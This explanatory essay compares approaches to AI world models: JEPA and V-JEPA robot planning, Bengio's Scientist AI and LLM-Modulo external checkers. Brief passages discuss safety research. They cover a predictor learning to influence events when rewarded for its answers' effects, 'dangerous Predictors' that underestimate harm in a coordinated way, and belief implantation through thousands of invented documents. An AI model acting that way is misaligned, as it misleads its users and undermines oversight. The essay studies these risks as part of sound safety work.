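*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that several different sets of hidden causes can fit the same observations equally well, so the observations alone may not identify the true one. Something else, such as a built-in assumption or a new kind of observation, must favour it.

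Probing studies have found other world-like representations in ordinary language models. The Communications of the ACM article *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes how Charles Jin trained a language model on programs that control a simulated robot. Late in training, the model wrote correct programs for more than 90% of requests, and a probe could read the robot's position and direction from the model's activity. To check that the probe wasn't computing these itself, Jin changed the meanings of the commands, and the probe failed to adapt.

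The philosopher Ben Levinstein concludes that language models form hypotheses about parts of the world and use them alongside shallower rules of thumb. This fits the evidence better than saying that they have a complete world model or none. The taxi models trained on shortest paths also passed a probing test but rarely coped with detours, so a model can represent its current location without having a coherent map of the possible routes.

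### LeCun's alternative: predicting abstract states

LeCun defines a world model as something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). In 2022 he proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a more abstract description instead of words or pixels. A model that predicts every pixel of a video must use computation on details such as flickering light and moving backgrounds, which rarely matter for deciding what to do. A JEPA's description can leave out these details.

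*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) sets out a recent version for robots. An encoder E turns the current observation o<sub>k</sub>, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called an embedding. A predictor P takes this embedding and an encoded action g(a<sub>k</sub>), such as moving the arm left, and predicts the embedding of the next observation. Training compares the prediction with the encoder's embedding of what the camera then saw:

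$$L = \lVert P(E(o_k), g(a_k)) - E(o_{k+1}) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(E)$$

The first part is the prediction error. The encoder could make this error zero by giving every image the same embedding, because the predictor would then always be right. This is the same kind of failure as answering "0" to every mathematics problem to win a majority vote. The second part, R(E), penalises embeddings that collapse to a constant, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The V-JEPA models, which learn from video, guard against collapse with a separate encoder that produces the embeddings to be predicted.

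To plan, the system encodes an image of the goal and predicts the results of different actions. It feeds each predicted embedding back into the predictor to predict several steps ahead, then chooses the sequence of actions that ends closest to the goal. Suppose the goal has the embedding (2, 1), and the system predicts that pushing a cup leads to (2, 0) and lifting it leads to (1, 3). The squared distances are 1 and 5, so it pushes the cup. If all the embeddings had collapsed to (0, 0), the distance would be 0 for every plan, whether or not it reached the goal.

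A basic JEPA gives one prediction rather than a credence for each possibility, so it has no credences to check against the laws of probability. For example, if a ball is equally likely to roll to −1 or +1, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0, where the ball never goes. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a version that predicts probabilities, but researchers have tested it only in theory and toy experiments.

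### What the V-JEPA systems have achieved

V-JEPA learns by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of a video. Its 2025 successor, V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of internet video, according to *RoboJEPA* (2026). V-JEPA 2's developers then trained a predictor on a small amount of robot data, without labels or rewards, to learn the effects of actions. The resulting system could move objects with a robot arm to match a goal image without training on that task.

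This is a substantial result, because robot data are scarce and video is plentiful. But *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) points out a drawback: the system has to search through many possible sequences of actions while it is running. Work in 2026 has mostly reused the encoder. *RoboJEPA* keeps it fixed and scales up the predictor, while *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) trains a new predictor and a component that chooses actions. Another system adds V-JEPA features to existing robot models that combine vision, language and action, so the approach can supplement ordinary models as well as compete with them.

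LeCun's company has not announced a product. In September 2026 its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, called its work a "research and building phase", as ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports.

These robot experiments measure whether an arm reaches its goal, not whether a system's beliefs about claims are accurate or consistent. Predicting how a cup will move could help a system answer questions about cups, but knowing who governs Venezuela or whether a drug is safe requires much more. A system can't learn most facts of this kind from video unless it also understands what people say and write.

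### Bengio's alternative: explaining what people say

Bengio's proposal deals directly with claims. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One component proposes theories to explain the data, with a probability for each. Another, the inference machine, answers questions using all the theories instead of trusting only the best one. If D is the data and T is a theory, the probability of an answer y is

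$$P(y \mid D) = \sum_T P(y \mid T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

The herbal remedy can again serve as an example, with made-up numbers. One theory, with a probability of 0.3, is that it harms the liver, in which case 20% of users would have abnormal blood tests. The other, with a probability of 0.7, is that it is harmless, in which case 2% would. The chance that a user has an abnormal test is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.074. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would estimate the chance at 0.02 and miss most of the risk.

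Credences calculated this way are self-consistent without a separate repair program, as long as the system uses the same theories and weights for every question. Here the chance of a normal test is 0.926, so it and the chance of an abnormal test add up to 1. The accuracy of the credences still depends on the theories and the probabilities given to them, and the system could leave out the true theory.

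Averaging over every possible theory would take far too much computation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design in which a neural network, the Predictor, estimates the answer. The Predictor can answer directly, or an Explainer can propose a small sample of relevant statements for it to judge and average over. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose the outline of a proof. Bengio and colleagues accept that the direct answers may be incoherent and rely partly on the slower method, which uses the Explainer, to improve them.

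### Keeping claims apart from facts

The data for a Scientist AI would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", a step Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. An advertisement for a remedy would become a statement that a certain company called the remedy safe on a certain date. That statement is true even if the remedy is dangerous. Only direct measurements, proved statements and the results of computer programs would enter the data as facts.

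The system must still estimate whether the claims are true. When someone asserts X, the Explainer has to include "X is true" among the possible explanations, but it can propose others, such as that the company wanted to sell more of the remedy. The system would therefore learn from what people write without being trained to imitate it. This addresses a basic problem with pretraining, which rewards a model for repeating a popular mistake.

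It could also help with the invented documents that Slocum and colleagues used to implant beliefs. A Scientist AI could in principle trace all 40,000 documents about hot ovens to a single source that made up the claim. But labels alone might achieve little, since the model in that experiment often believed claims from documents marked as false. If contextualization works, it will be because the training objective makes the system use the labels.

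Bengio and colleagues assume that true claims will usually explain what people say better than false ones, because one fact can account for many people's statements, but they say experiments must confirm this. Krestnikov's small models give a reason to doubt it, since they did not favor correct solutions over wrong ones that followed a single false rule. A shared misconception can also be a simple explanation of what many people say. A Scientist AI could use measurements to settle whether a claim is true, but only if someone had made relevant measurements.

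The design also requires consequence invariance, which means that training must never reward the system for the effects of its answers on the world. Such rewards could teach it to influence events instead of predicting them. The system can still be trained on how past events turned out, as long as the data are fixed in advance. If the system's forecasts affect later events, those events can enter the data for a future training run.

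Bengio and colleagues use this restriction in a mathematical argument for safety. A dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, so they argue that such Predictors are rare among those with a similar training error. If no more than one in a billion were dangerous, and training made them at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of producing one would be at most one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, and the argument depends on the real ones being small. It also doesn't cover ordinary errors due to a lack of data.

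### What LawZero has built so far

Much of the Scientist AI exists only as a specification. The July 2026 paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes future experiments to test the paper's assumptions. An experimental paper on LawZero's research page tests whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity, not whether a Scientist AI would be accurate.

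In late July, the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources for training and evaluating "core components" of the system (LawZero, 2026). As of 10 November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as something researchers were building. So no results yet show whether separating claims from facts makes a large model more accurate, or whether the Explainer makes it more consistent.

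### Does the accuracy come from the structure or the signal?

No architecture can by itself ensure that a world model matches the real world. A good JEPA trained on a simulation in which gravity followed an inverse-cube law would learn to predict inverse-cube motion. A Scientist AI whose instruments all gave the same false readings would have good reason to believe them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this when they define honesty as reporting the probabilities that the data support, which can be wrong if the data are inadequate or the starting assumptions are bad. More computing power brings the Predictor closer to those probabilities even when they are wrong.

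Structure can still affect how much a system learns from a given signal, as the experiments with planets and with positions on a line show. To measure this for JEPA, researchers would need to give the same video and robot data to a system that predicts pixels. *From Generation to Simulation* describes some evidence of this kind. One study attributes JEPA's success in planning to the combination of action data and prediction in an abstract space. Another finds that predicting the future, rather than reconstructing images, makes a video model's internal activity informative about actions.

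The first of these findings is evidence that both the structure and the signal matter. A model can learn from video that people open umbrellas when it rains, but it needs experience of acting to learn that opening an umbrella doesn't make it rain. V-JEPA 2 could control a robot only after it had trained on a robot's actions, so its success doesn't show that its architecture can work without an outside signal, though the architecture may well have reduced how much robot data it needed.

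A fair test of the Scientist AI would compare it with an ordinary language model trained on the same measurements, proofs and contextualized claims. If the two were equally accurate on new questions, the benefit would come from the data. If the Scientist AI did better, researchers could remove the Explainer to see whether averaging over explanations was responsible. They could also check whether the system did better on misconceptions that many writers share but no measurement in its data contradicts. Those would be the hardest case, because the measurements wouldn't directly correct the false belief.

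### Ordinary models with outside checks

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues for keeping language models and connecting them to programs that check their work. He doesn't think language models can guarantee correctness by themselves. In his approach, called LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a solution and an outside program accepts or rejects it. His example is Google's AlphaProof, which wrote mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean. When Lean's checker rejected a proof, AlphaProof tried again until it found one that it accepted.

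The approach works with existing kinds of language models, and because the checker is external, a model's confidence in a wrong answer can't override it. Several earlier results support the same strategy. Running a Python program overturned some wrong majority votes, training on the outcomes of events made forecasts more accurate and more consistent, and Gemini 3 accepted that it was 2025 after a web search.

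According to Communications of the ACM, tools that check a model's answers have to suit the task, which makes them a poor fit for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. Chatbots can look things up, but they may retrieve the wrong passage or a false one. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that an empirical premise, such as a claim about the liver, is true.

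Even LawZero plans to work with ordinary models at first. Its immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing systems, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. LawZero might build a completely new model later.

Tools and world models also overlap, since a tool can contain a world model. An ordinary language model could handle the Manhattan detours by calling a navigation program, which would find a new route on a real map. That map is a separate world model, built by people who recorded the streets. LeCun and Bengio want AI systems to learn world models for themselves, including for the many subjects where nobody has built one.
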